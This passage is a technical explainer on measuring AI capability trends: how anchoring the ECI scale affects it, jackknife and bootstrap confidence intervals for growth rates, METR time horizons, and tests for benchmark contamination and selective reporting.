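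The same caution applies to comparisons between indexes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) builds a separate index from mathematics questions alone and also fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Even if mathematics had improved twice as fast as other skills between those models, this index would show the same 20-point gain as the general index. The rebuilt index in *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses more benchmarks but fixes the same two scores. If its frontier resembles Epoch AI's between mid-2024 and mid-2025, the fixed scores guarantee much of the resemblance. Agreement about later models is better evidence that the choice of benchmarks makes little difference.

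Errors in the estimated capabilities of the two fixed models also affect the rest of the ECI scale. If each capability had an independent error of 0.05 units, the error in the 0.84-unit gap between them would be about 0.07 units, or 8%, and every other gap would stretch or shrink by the same proportion. Choosing GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are 1.05 units apart, would reduce the error to 7%, but it would also fix the average rate of progress over a longer part of the trend.

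The exact model versions also matter. Ho and colleagues estimate the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and the October version at 1.97, and setting the October version to 130 by mistake would stretch their scale by 24%. For GPT-5, Epoch AI specifies the medium reasoning setting. Epoch AI also says in its FAQ that it may revisit the two calibration points as it includes new models and benchmarks, so the analyst should save those points with the data.

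An analyst can try both anchors with a single fit. The ECI formula is linear, so it can convert the saved capabilities from a WinoGrande-anchored fit into ECI-style scores. Any error that only stretches or shifts all the original capabilities cancels out in the conversion.

### Outputs that do not depend on the unit

Some results do not depend on the unit, so the analyst can compare them across draws without choosing between the two anchors. These results measure different things from an absolute growth rate.

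| Output | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Growth rate with WinoGrande as the anchor | How fast do the frontier's predicted odds on WinoGrande rise? |
| Growth rate on the ECI scale | How fast does the frontier rise, compared with the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5? |
| Slope ratio | Has progress become faster or slower? |
| Gap in months of progress | How far is one model ahead of another at the frontier's usual pace? |
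| Time to go from 20% to 80% on a named benchmark | How soon does progress of this kind turn a hard benchmark into an easy one? |

A slope ratio divides one growth rate by another from the same fit, so the unit cancels. In the example above, the ratio is 0.67 before the draw and 0.90 after it on both scales. Ratios can also be compared across measures with unrelated units. For example, Epoch AI reports a trend roughly two to three times as steep for reasoning models on three different metrics. A ratio cannot show whether progress is fast or slow in absolute terms, because doubling both rates leaves it unchanged.

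To express a gap in months, the analyst divides it by the annual growth rate and multiplies by 12. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is a little over four months at 0.55 units a year. The growth rate has to come from the same draw as the gap, so that the unit cancels, and from a suitable period. A gap of 5 ECI points is 10 months at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, but about 4 months at the more recent rate of 14. Months of progress are useful for comparing companies, but the analyst can't use them to detect an acceleration, because a frontier that follows its trend line always advances by 12 months a year.

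The time needed to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark measures absolute pace. At 14 points a year on the capability scale, this would take about 11 months for ARC-AGI, which requires 13 points, and two and a half years for WeirdML, which requires 35. The time depends on the benchmark's slope multiplied by the growth rate, and changing the scale's unit has opposite effects on the two, which cancel out. The chosen benchmark has to stay in every draw, as an anchor does, and error in its fitted slope adds to the error in the result.

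Stretching the whole scale evenly doesn't affect unit-free outputs, but stretching one part more than another can still change them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals between scores. Epoch AI treats the ECI as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, though it cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI points.

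The objection matters for slope ratios. Suppose the frontier scores 1, 2 and 3 in three successive years, which gives equal gains and a slope ratio of 1. Squaring the scores to get 1, 4 and 9 keeps the models in the same order, but the gains become 3 and 5, and the ratio becomes 1.67. The squared scores would predict exactly the same benchmark results if a suitably altered curve replaced the logistic one. The straight line that stops at 0% and 100% matched Ho and colleagues' data about as well as the logistic curve, so refitting each draw with it partly tests how much a slope ratio depends on the curve's shape.

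## From the subset spread to a confidence interval

Ho and colleagues report an interval of 0.43 to 0.64, but it reflects only refits on subsets of the same benchmark pool. A confidence interval for the choice of benchmarks would have to account for the other pools an analyst might have started from, and could be three times as wide.

The difference arises because the subsets share most of their benchmarks. Removing fewer benchmarks narrows the range of estimates, so its width means little until the analyst corrects for the share removed.

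### An example with six benchmarks

Suppose a pool has six benchmarks, which imply growth rates of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 units a year, and the overall growth rate is their average, 0.55. A real fit is more complicated, but an average has a known standard error that we can compare the check with. If the six benchmarks are independent draws from a much larger set of possible benchmarks, the standard error is s/√n, where n is the number of benchmarks and s is the standard deviation of their growth rates. Here s is 0.187, so the standard error is 0.187/√6, or 0.076.

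There are 15 ways to remove two of the six benchmarks. Removing the two slowest leaves an average of 0.65, removing the two fastest leaves 0.45, and the other 13 averages lie in between. The standard deviation of all 15 averages is 0.054, which is too small by a factor of √2 to use as the standard error of the six-benchmark average. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of removed benchmarks.

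| Benchmarks removed | Possible subsets | Range of averages | Standard deviation of averages | Multiplier | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.034 | 2.24 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.054 | 1.41 | 0.076 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0.076 | 1.00 | 0.076 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.35 to 0.75 | 0.108 | 0.71 | 0.076 |

The uncorrected spread triples from the top row to the bottom row, although the six benchmarks are the same in every row. The spread equals the standard error only when the analyst removes exactly half of the benchmarks.

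### The correction

The multiplier follows from two standard results about averages. Let r be the number of benchmarks kept and d the number removed, so that r + d = n. If the r benchmarks in a subset were independent draws, the variance of their average would be s²/r. They come instead from a pool of only n benchmarks, without repeats, and this reduces the variance in proportion to the share removed:

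variance across subsets = (s²/r) × (d/n)

The squared standard error of the full average is s²/n. Dividing that by the variance across subsets leaves r/d, which gives

(standard error)² = (r/d) × variance across subsets

The analyst therefore multiplies the standard deviation across subsets by √(r/d). This method is the delete-d jackknife, which removes d observations at a time; the original 1949 jackknife removes one. *A General Theory for Jackknife Variance Estimation* (Shao and Wu, 1989) shows when the delete-d jackknife gives the right answer for estimates that are not averages.

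Using every subset is impossible for a real pool, because there are about 470 million ways to remove 10 benchmarks from 38. Busch and Moehlis (2014), in *A Nonparametric Adaptive Nonlinear Statistical Filter*, give the formula for a random selection of m subsets:

(standard error)² = r/(d × m) × Σ(g_i − g)²

Here g_i is the growth rate from subset i, and g can be either the growth rate from the full pool or the average over the subsets. If g is the full-pool rate, any consistent difference between the subsets and the full pool adds to the standard error. The choice makes little difference for Ho and colleagues' results, since a gap of 0.01 between the two values of g would raise the standard deviation only from 0.054 to 0.055.

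If the analyst protects an anchor such as WinoGrande from removal, r and d should include only the benchmarks that could have been removed. Removing 10 of the other 37 gives r/d = 2.7. The resulting interval does not account for how the estimate might change with a different anchor.

### What 0.43 to 0.64 becomes

The estimates from Ho and colleagues' benchmark selections have a standard deviation of about 0.054. The multiplier that converts this to a standard error depends on the share of benchmarks removed, which they do not state. The intervals below are centred on their median of 0.54 and extend 1.96 standard errors to each side.

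| Share removed | Multiplier | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.054 | 0.43 to 0.65 |
| 25% | 1.73 | 0.094 | 0.36 to 0.72 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 0.108 | 0.33 to 0.75 |
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.162 | 0.22 to 0.86 |

If Ho and colleagues removed half the benchmarks, their interval is correct apart from a rounding difference. If they removed 10%, the same 100 refits are compatible with growth rates that differ by a factor of almost four. At those rates, the frontier would gain between 0.7 and 2.6 units over three years.

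If they removed more than half, the corrected interval would be narrower than the one they report. It seems unlikely that they removed that much, because removing 60% would leave the average model with only three scores.

The correction also magnifies the error from using a limited number of draws. With 100 draws, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 7%, or 0.004 here. At a 10% removal share, that error moves each end of the interval by about 0.02. With 1,000 draws, the shift would be less than 0.01.

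The standard error measures how far one pool's estimate is likely to be from the average over all the pools that could have been drawn. If two analysts independently drew pools of 38, both estimates would contain error, so the standard error of the difference between them would be √2 times as large. With half the benchmarks removed, it is 0.076, and the two growth rates could easily be 0.15 apart. This assumes that the pool resembles a random draw from some wider set of benchmarks, which random removal cannot test.

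### Where the correction is only approximate

Unlike an average of benchmark results, a growth rate can jump when a small change in the scores alters which models are on the frontier.

Shao and Wu show that jumps of this kind can make the one-at-a-time jackknife unreliable, even with unlimited data. Their standard example is a quantile, such as the median. Among the six benchmarks, removing any one of the three fastest leaves a median of 0.5, and removing any one of the three slowest leaves 0.6, which gives a corrected standard error of 0.112. If the two middle benchmarks had implied rates of 0.54 and 0.56 instead of 0.5 and 0.6, the one-at-a-time standard error would fall to 0.022, because it depends only on the gap between those two values. The standard error from removing three at a time would fall only from 0.102 to 0.095, because it uses information from more of the pool.

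For quantiles, Shao and Wu prove that the method works in large samples if the number removed grows faster than the square root of the sample size and the number kept also keeps growing. The square root of 38 is about 6, so removing 10 or 19 benchmarks fits this condition better than removing 1 or 4. But the proof applies as the sample grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee that the method works with 38 benchmarks. It also doesn't directly cover the selection of frontier models, which depends on the highest score so far rather than on a quantile.

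Repeating the check at several removal shares would test whether the spreads match the formula's predictions. If removing 10 of 38 benchmarks gives a standard deviation of 0.054, the formula predicts 0.031 for removing 4 and 0.090 for removing 19. Rough agreement would mean that the growth rate behaves enough like an average for the correction to be useful. A much higher standard deviation when removing 19, such as 0.14, would be a reason to base the interval on the smaller shares.

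### What correlated scores imply

The formula also treats benchmarks as independent, although many of them test similar skills. Epoch AI measured how similarly its benchmarks rank models, using only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with each of the others. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in exactly the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. (Its description of the analysis lists the two figures the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

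These correlations are high partly because newer models do better on almost everything. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Nearly any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

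Suppose capability rises by 0.55 units a year and two benchmarks each measure it with an independent error of 0.4 units. The correlation between their measurements is 0.80 if the models' release dates are spread evenly over five years, but 0.14 if they are spread evenly over one year. The errors are independent in both cases, so the two benchmarks would provide independent estimates of the growth rate.

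Perfect rank correlation doesn't imply equal growth rates either. Suppose three models released a year apart have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 according to one benchmark, and 1, 1.5 and 2 according to another. Both benchmarks rank the models in the same order, but the first implies twice the growth rate of the second.

The standard error depends on something else, which is whether similar benchmarks deviate from the overall growth rate in the same direction. This could happen if companies put more effort into coding than into other skills, so that every coding benchmark showed unusually fast progress. If the benchmarks come in families of k members, and the growth rates within a family have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of an average is larger than the simple formula gives by a factor of

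√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With families of four and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.38. Epoch AI's correlation of 0.79 describes the order of models, not growth rates, so using it in the formula, which would give a factor of 1.84, would be a mistake.

### Removing whole families

The analyst can account for such correlations without estimating them by removing related benchmarks together. Suppose the six benchmarks in the example form three families, with growth rates of 0.3 and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.7 and 0.8. Removing one family leaves an average of 0.65, 0.55 or 0.45. The standard deviation of these averages is 0.082, compared with 0.054 when any two benchmarks can be removed. The multiplier is √2 in both cases, because both methods keep twice as many benchmarks as they remove. Removing whole families therefore gives a standard error of 0.115 instead of 0.076.

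The increase comes from similarity within families. If the families had instead paired 0.3 with 0.8, 0.4 with 0.7, and 0.5 with 0.6, every family would have averaged 0.55, and removing one would have changed nothing. The choice of families can therefore matter as much as the number of benchmarks removed, so the analyst should fix the grouping before any refits.

The 39 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues list in their data appendix could form nine families. Other groupings would be just as reasonable.

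| Family | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | FrontierMath, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K |
| Software and technical work | SWE-bench Verified, Aider polyglot, GSO-Bench, Terminal Bench, WeirdML, Cybench, CadEval |
| Computer use and office work | OSWorld, OSUniverse, The Agent Company, DeepResearch Bench |
| Language and common sense | WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA, LAMBADA, SuperGLUE, Adversarial NLI, CommonSenseQA 2 |
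| Knowledge and science | MMLU, TriviaQA, OpenBookQA, ARC Challenge, ScienceQA, GPQA Diamond |
| Mixed reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard, LiveBench, SimpleBench, ARC-AGI |
| Images and video | GeoBench, VideoMME, Visual Physics Comprehension Test |
| Games | Balrog, Factorio Learning Environment |
| Long texts and writing | Fiction.LiveBench, Lech Mazur Writing |

With nine families there are only 36 ways to remove two, so the analyst can run them all instead of drawing at random. The multiplier is √(7/2), or 1.87. A standard error estimated from only nine families is imprecise. A t-distribution allows for this by extending the 95% interval 2.31 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, which makes it 18% wider.

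The families differ in size, so some refits have much less data than others. Removing the games and writing families takes away 4 benchmarks, but removing the software and language families takes away 14. The formula still counts every family equally. Survey statisticians have the same difficulty when they remove groups of people or places. *Weight adjustments for the grouped jackknife variance estimator* compares the standard formula with two alternatives for groups of unequal size, using simulations based on US school districts. For benchmarks, splitting the largest families into sensible smaller ones is a simple way to reduce the imbalance.

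Removing a family can also cut links. Most of the benchmarks in the language family date from 2022 or earlier, and without them many early models would have few scores left. If WinoGrande is the anchor, it has to stay even when the rest of its family is removed.

Family removal also fixes the distortion that occurs when a single benchmark appears in the pool as two entries, which roughly doubles its weight in the fit. Suppose the benchmark with a growth rate of 0.8 becomes two entries with the same rate. The average over the pool rises from 0.55 to 0.59, and an analyst who treats the seven entries as independent gets a standard error of 0.074, slightly lower than the original 0.076 even though nobody has collected new data. Removing one benchmark at a time, and always removing those two entries together, gives a standard error of 0.096. The uncertainty has increased because the estimate now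 depends more heavily on one benchmark.

### Drawing benchmarks with replacement

The bootstrap is the main alternative to random removal. The analyst draws as many benchmarks as the pool contains, putting each one back before drawing the next. With a pool of 38, a typical draw includes about 24 different benchmarks, some of them two or three times, and leaves out the other 14. A benchmark drawn twice counts double in the fit.

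Each bootstrap draw is as large as the original pool, so the spread needs almost no correction. In the six-benchmark example, the bootstrap's standard error is 0.070, 9% below the correct 0.076. With 38 benchmarks, the shortfall is about 1%. The analyst also doesn't have to choose a removal share, so readers don't need to know one to interpret the interval.

The bootstrap has drawbacks for this kind of data. A typical draw contains only 24 different benchmarks, and the average model has results on about 4.7 of them. The minimum-score rule has to count each benchmark only once, because a repeated result provides no new link. If too many models drop out, the analyst can't make the bootstrap leave out fewer benchmarks, whereas random removal can be rerun with a smaller share removed. An unprotected anchor would be missing from 36% of the draws.

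METR uses a bootstrap for its time horizons, and its method shows how to handle related tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, tested models on 170 tasks and grouped similar tasks into families. They made about eight attempts per task with each model. Their bootstrap has three steps:

1. Draw task families with replacement.
2. Within each family drawn, draw tasks with replacement.
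3. Within each task drawn, draw attempts with replacement.

They then recalculated the time horizons and the trend. After 10,000 repetitions, the 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days, around an estimate of 207. Drawing families first means that similar tasks tend to be included or left out together. The other two steps add the uncertainty from having only some of the possible tasks in each family and from chance variation between attempts. Ho and colleagues could not have resampled this way below the benchmark level, because their data contain average scores but no results on individual questions.

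Kwa and colleagues also limit the influence of large families by dividing each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of four tasks then counts as much as two single tasks, instead of four. An analyst combining benchmarks could weight them the same way. Splitting one benchmark in two would then raise its influence by 41% instead of 100%.

METR's intervals for individual models are far wider than its interval for the trend. METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit is 11 times the lower one, compared with only 1.4 times for the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues explain that the errors are highly correlated between models. Tasks that take people the same time can differ a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a draw with unusually hard tasks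 lowers every model's time horizon. If every time horizon falls by half, the trend line moves down but its slope stays the same.

A subset of benchmarks that raises every model's capability score by 0.2 leaves the growth rate unchanged, so wide intervals for individual models don't necessarily mean a wide interval for the growth rate. The errors cancel only if each draw uses the same benchmarks for every model. METR resamples separately for each model when it calculates intervals for time horizons, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). That is fine for one model's interval, but fitting a trend to separately resampled models would turn the shared error into extra scatter. Random removal avoids this problem because each draw refits all the models on the same benchmarks.

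METR's experience also suggests that grouping tasks into narrow families can miss important similarities between them. By March 2026 the set had grown to about 230 tasks in about 80 families, and METR considered the selection of tasks the most important source of uncertainty in its results. When it left out the 34 publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributes the model's gains over Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks almost entirely to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that accounts for 5 of the 34.

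If METR had removed 34 tasks at random, the chance of removing all five RE-Bench tasks would have been about 1 in 18,000. Drawing by family might not help much, because the task names suggest that the five belong to separate families. A bootstrap over 80 families would then leave out all five less than 1% of the time. METR notes that all five involve optimization, which Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at, but the families may not reflect this similarity. An analyst who groups benchmarks by subject could similarly overlook a shared format or scoring method.

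### Adding the uncertainty of the trend line

Ho and colleagues' regression interval of 0.45 to 0.67 covers a separate source of error, the scatter of the frontier models around the trend line. Its width implies a standard error of about 0.056, almost the same as the 0.054 from random removal, assuming they removed half the benchmarks.

If the two errors are independent, their squares add:

√(0.054² + 0.056²) = 0.078

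The combined 95% interval is 0.55 ± 0.15, or about 0.40 to 0.70. If Ho and colleagues removed 20% of the benchmarks, the interval would be about 0.31 to 0.79, and the choice of benchmarks would account for nearly 80% of the combined variance. In that case, knowing what share they removed would narrow the interval more than adding several frontier models would.

Adding the squares of the two standard errors counts some of the error twice, because the same faulty score can increase both. Suppose one frontier model scores higher on a benchmark than its general ability warrants. The model then lies further above the trend line, which widens the regression interval. Removing the benchmark also changes the growth rate, which widens the spread across subsets.

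The overlap covers only errors that scatter the models around the line. If the pool contains many benchmarks that favor recent models, later scores may be too high by a steadily growing amount. The models can then lie close to a line that is too steep, and the regression interval will not reflect the error. Random removal reveals this error to the extent that the benchmarks differ in how much they favor recent models.

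When half the benchmarks are removed, double counting could have a modest effect on the interval. The widest interval is 0.40 to 0.70, if the two errors don't overlap. The narrowest is about 0.44 to 0.66, if the larger error entirely contains the smaller one.

An analyst who wants a better estimate can measure the overlap with three separate checks. One removes benchmarks at random, another removes models, and a third removes individual scores. Each produces a variance, which the analyst rescales by its own value of r/d. An error in a single score affects all three, so subtracting the third variance from the sum of the other two counts it only once:

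total variance = benchmark variance + model variance − score variance

If the standard errors were 0.054, 0.056 and 0.03, the total would be 0.072 and the interval 0.41 to 0.69. The check that removes models has its own weakness, because the analyst must pick the frontier again each time, and a model that was just below it may replace one that was removed. In a similar analysis, Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI systems would reach a time horizon of one month, and resampled tasks, attempts and models separately to see how much each contributed to the uncertainty in that date.

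## Removing benchmarks on purpose: one at a time, by group, and by worst case

Random removal shows how much the growth rate varies across typical selections of benchmarks, but not which benchmarks cause the variation, because each draw removes several at once and mixes their effects. It also rarely settles a specific doubt. A critic who suspects that companies train their models for the benchmarks they advertise will want to see the results without those benchmarks, but a random draw will almost never remove exactly that group. To address either problem, the analyst has to choose which benchmarks to remove.

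### One benchmark at a time

The simplest deliberate check is to leave out each benchmark in turn, refit everything, and record how much the growth rate changes, which is that benchmark's influence. A pool of 38 benchmarks needs 38 refits, or 37 if WinoGrande stays in as the anchor. At five seconds each, the refits take about three minutes.

For an average, the influence has an exact formula. Removing benchmark i changes the average by

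(ḡ − g_i)/(n − 1)

where g_i is the growth rate that the benchmark implies, ḡ is the average over the pool and n is the number of benchmarks. In the six-benchmark example, removing the fastest benchmark, at 0.8, lowers the average of 0.55 by 0.25/5, or 0.05. In a pool of 38, removing a benchmark equally far above the average would lower it by only 0.007.

The random-removal interval gives a rough estimate of how much removing one benchmark would change the growth rate in a real fit. The interval implies a standard error of 0.054 if Ho and colleagues removed half the benchmarks, or 0.094 if they removed a quarter. The standard error is the standard deviation of the leave-one-out growth rates multiplied by √37, so removing one benchmark would typically change the growth rate by between 0.009 and 0.015 units a year. A benchmark that changed it by 0.05 would deserve a close look.

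Such a benchmark may show unusually fast or slow progress, which is evidence about AI. But it may also be one of the few benchmarks linking old and new models, or the one that keeps an important frontier model above the minimum number of scores. In those cases, its large influence comes from gaps in the data. The records saved from each refit should show which explanation is right.

Removing one benchmark at a time can miss cases where the estimate depends on a pair. If either of two benchmarks is enough to link old models to new ones, removing one changes little because the other still links them, but removing both could distort the whole scale. A pool of 38 benchmarks has 703 pairs, so an analyst can check them all in about an hour.

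A leave-one-out test can also have a different purpose. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) estimated how well benchmarks predict one another rather than a growth rate. The study used results for 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) on all 12 benchmarks, taken from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests every model under the same set-up. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customer requests.

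Zhu hid each benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, first using their average and then using three factors, which are combinations of benchmarks that tend to rise and fall together. For the four work benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 on standardized scores, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. The three factors did better only with linear prediction methods. The average did better with methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

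A single number therefore accounts for most of the differences between these models, but probably not all of them. We can learn little from this result about how much any benchmark affects the growth rate. Release timing and model size alone explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores, since newer and larger models tend to do better on everything. Zhu also fitted a separate prediction rule for each hidden benchmark. If scores on one benchmark rose twice as fast as on the others, its rule could adjust for that and still predict the scores perfectly, even though removing that benchmark would lower the growth rate.

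### Removing benchmarks that fail a test

An analyst may have reason to distrust certain benchmarks before seeing how removing them changes the estimate of progress. One common reason is contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data. If newer models have seen more of the questions, their scores will exaggerate progress.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) removed benchmarks on these grounds. It estimates how fast the price of AI services falls after adjusting for rising capability, so its main result is not a frontier growth rate either. The adjustment needs a capability score, which Zhu fitted to 4,605 results on 64 benchmarks. Zhu first fitted the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models, then held their difficulties and slopes fixed while estimating everything else.

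The test for suspect benchmarks compares models released in different calendar years. A benchmark fails if models from one period score higher or lower on it than expected from their overall capability, after a correction for scores near the maximum. Contamination could cause this, but so could other differences between the models. Nine of the ten linking benchmarks had enough data for the test, and six of those nine failed: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, ARC Challenge, HellaSwag, GSM8K and WinoGrande.

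Zhu then refitted the capability scores without those six. The table shows the effect on two results for January 2025 to July 2026: the annual fall in the logarithm of the adjusted price, and the rise in the average capability of the models on sale, in standard deviations. Each row uses a different method of handling errors in the capability scores.

| Treatment of capability scores | Price decline, all ten | Price decline, six removed | Difference (95% interval) | Capability gain, all ten | Capability gain, six removed |
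|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw 20 plausible values for each model | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) | 1.46 | 1.57 |
| Pull imprecise scores toward the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| Treat the scores as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) | 1.48 | 1.55 |

In the last row, the removal reduces the estimated fall in price from 59% to 32% a year. The first row shows a smaller change, and its interval includes zero. Zhu does not know which treatment is right for these data.

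The capability gain is the closest of these results to a growth rate, and removing the six benchmarks raised it by only 5% to 8%, which is mildly reassuring about contamination. But the gain describes the average model on sale, not the frontier, and because it is measured in standard deviations, it would not change if the whole scale were stretched evenly. The price decline changed mainly because the estimated relation between price and capability became flatter. In the last row, one extra standard deviation of capability went with a rise of 1.00 in the log price before the removal and 0.48 after it.

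Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.998. But growth rates and price indexes could still change, because they depend on the distances between models, which rankings ignore. An analyst who removes suspect benchmarks should therefore report the new growth rate as well as the similarity of the rankings.

The list of six is open to question. A second test compared models released before and after each benchmark came out. Only three of the ten linking benchmarks had enough data for this test, and all three failed, including WeirdML and OTIS Mock AIME, which had passed the calendar-year test. Of the ten, only MATH Level 5 was flagged by neither test, and it had too little data for the second. Removing every suspect benchmark would leave almost nothing to link older models to newer ones.

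The same difficulty affects Ho and colleagues' scale, because WinoGrande sets its unit. GPQA Diamond, otherwise a reasonable replacement, failed the calendar-year test too.

### Benchmarks that companies report

Companies may optimize their models for certain benchmarks or publish only favorable results. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks that developers report with ones they don't. They searched the blog posts, papers and videos of eight AI developers and counted a benchmark as reported if at least one developer had published a result on it. This gave 26 reported benchmarks and 15 unreported ones.

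The unreported benchmarks tend to be newer and harder, so Ho and colleagues kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later. Nine reported benchmarks remained, including FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, which tests whether a model can operate a desktop computer. They compared the nine with the ten unreported benchmarks that had results for the most models.

Ho and colleagues added the same anchor benchmark to both groups, fitted each group separately, and averaged the difference in estimated capability across models. They repeated this with each benchmark as the anchor. On average, estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher in the fits to the reported group. They describe this as a sixth of a year of progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is slightly more than a fifth, or about two and a half months.

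Any two groups of benchmarks will give somewhat different capabilities, so a difference of 0.12 could be due to chance. A permutation test checks this by ignoring the labels and dividing the same benchmarks into two groups at random many times. The p-value is the share of these random splits that give a difference at least as large as the real one. By convention, a result is statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

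Suppose that, in the six-benchmark example, companies report only the three benchmarks with growth rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. The reported benchmarks average 0.67 and the other three average 0.43, a difference of 0.23 before rounding. There are 20 ways to choose three benchmarks out of six, and 2 of them give the chosen three a lead at least that large, so the p-value is 0.10. Even if companies reported exactly the three fastest benchmarks, the p-value would be 0.05. With so few benchmarks, the test could not give a significant result (a p-value below 0.05), however selectively companies reported.

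Ho and colleagues had more benchmarks and divided them at random 100 times for each anchor. The p-values ranged from 0.1 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so random groups produced a difference this large about a fifth of the time. They conclude that there is no statistically significant evidence of optimization or selective reporting.

A p-value of 0.22 is weak evidence that there is no effect. If the random differences follow a normal distribution around zero and the test counts only differences in favor of the reported group, this p-value implies a standard deviation of about 0.16 units, so a difference would have to reach about 0.26 units to be significant. The test would miss a true effect of that size, worth more than five months of progress, half the time. If the test counts differences in both directions, the threshold is about 0.19 units, or four months. Repeating the test with different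 anchors doesn't help much, because every repetition uses nearly the same scores.

The groups also differ in subject. The unreported benchmarks include tests of identifying where photographs were taken, playing games and judging how objects will move, so a difference between the groups could reflect uneven skills instead of optimization. Optimization could also go unnoticed if training for a reported benchmark improves performance on similar unreported ones.

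The comparison covers levels of capability, not growth rates. An equal boost to every model would leave the growth rate unchanged. But if the reported group's advantage rose steadily from zero to 0.24 units over two and a half years, it would still average about 0.12 units, while the growth rate would be almost 0.10 units a year higher in that group. An analyst could test for this by running the same random divisions and recording the difference in growth rates each time.

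### Early and recent data

An analyst can remove a period by dropping old benchmarks, which measures the same years of progress with different tests, or by dropping old models, which changes the years that the trend line covers. Ho and colleagues took the second approach and left out results from before 2023. Including those results lowers the growth rate from 0.55 units a year to 0.42.

The early results add only about 8% to the number of scores, but their dates give them a large effect on the slope. Including them gives a growth rate of 0.42, just below the random-removal interval of 0.43 to 0.64, and lowers the estimate more than nearly all of the 100 random selections did. None of those selections could have revealed this effect, since they all used data from 2023 onward.

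Correcting the random-removal interval for a removal share of 25% would widen it to 0.36–0.72, which includes the lower growth rate of 0.42. This would be a coincidence, because the interval describes uncertainty about which benchmarks to include, and the lower rate comes from using different years.

Both rates may be right for their own periods. In the longer data set, the gain from an early version of GPT-3 to GPT-4 is about 0.6 units, while the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is about 1.0. Many people found the later gain less impressive, and Ho and colleagues suggest this was because so many models were released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. They also caution that the capability estimates for the earliest models rest on sparse data, so the 0.6 figure may be wrong.

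Including the early results lowers the frontier score forecast for October 2028 to about 3.8, from 4.4 in the main analysis. Ho and colleagues prefer the data from 2023 onward, partly because they consider the early models less representative of future ones. The longer trend would also have underestimated progress over the most recent year by more than the shorter one. They still report both trends because choosing the starting year gives an analyst another way to overfit the data.

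Estimates of time horizon growth are similarly sensitive to the period measured. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, but possibly every four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 and the faster one by 8.

A check on a long trend can also look more reassuring than it is. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, it tested only models from 2023 onward and combined the new estimates with its old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The doubling time stayed at 196 days, but some of that stability was guaranteed because the earliest estimates had not changed.

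### Separate domains

Removing all the benchmarks in a domain, such as coding, shows how much the overall growth rate depends on them. To estimate how fast coding itself has improved, we can instead keep only the coding benchmarks. The resulting rate can be very different from the overall rate, even when removing the coding benchmarks changes the overall rate little.

Suppose that 7 of 38 benchmarks test coding and imply a growth rate of 0.80 units a year, while the other 31 imply 0.49. If the overall rate is the average across all 38 benchmarks, it is about 0.55. Removing the coding benchmarks lowers it by only 0.06, to 0.49, even though coding is improving more than 60% faster than everything else.

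METR's original time-horizon estimates relied on software and research tasks that took people between one second and 16 hours, so they could not show whether other skills were improving in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes similar exponential trends in other domains, though the absolute time horizons can differ by orders of magnitude.

AI capability can differ greatly between two domains and still grow at the same rate in both. If AI systems had a time horizon 100 times shorter in one domain than in another, and both horizons doubled every seven months, the weaker domain would stay almost four years behind. Removing either domain could then change the estimated level of capability a lot but barely change the estimated growth rate. METR's results suggest this pattern, although trends with similar shapes can still have noticeably different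 doubling times.

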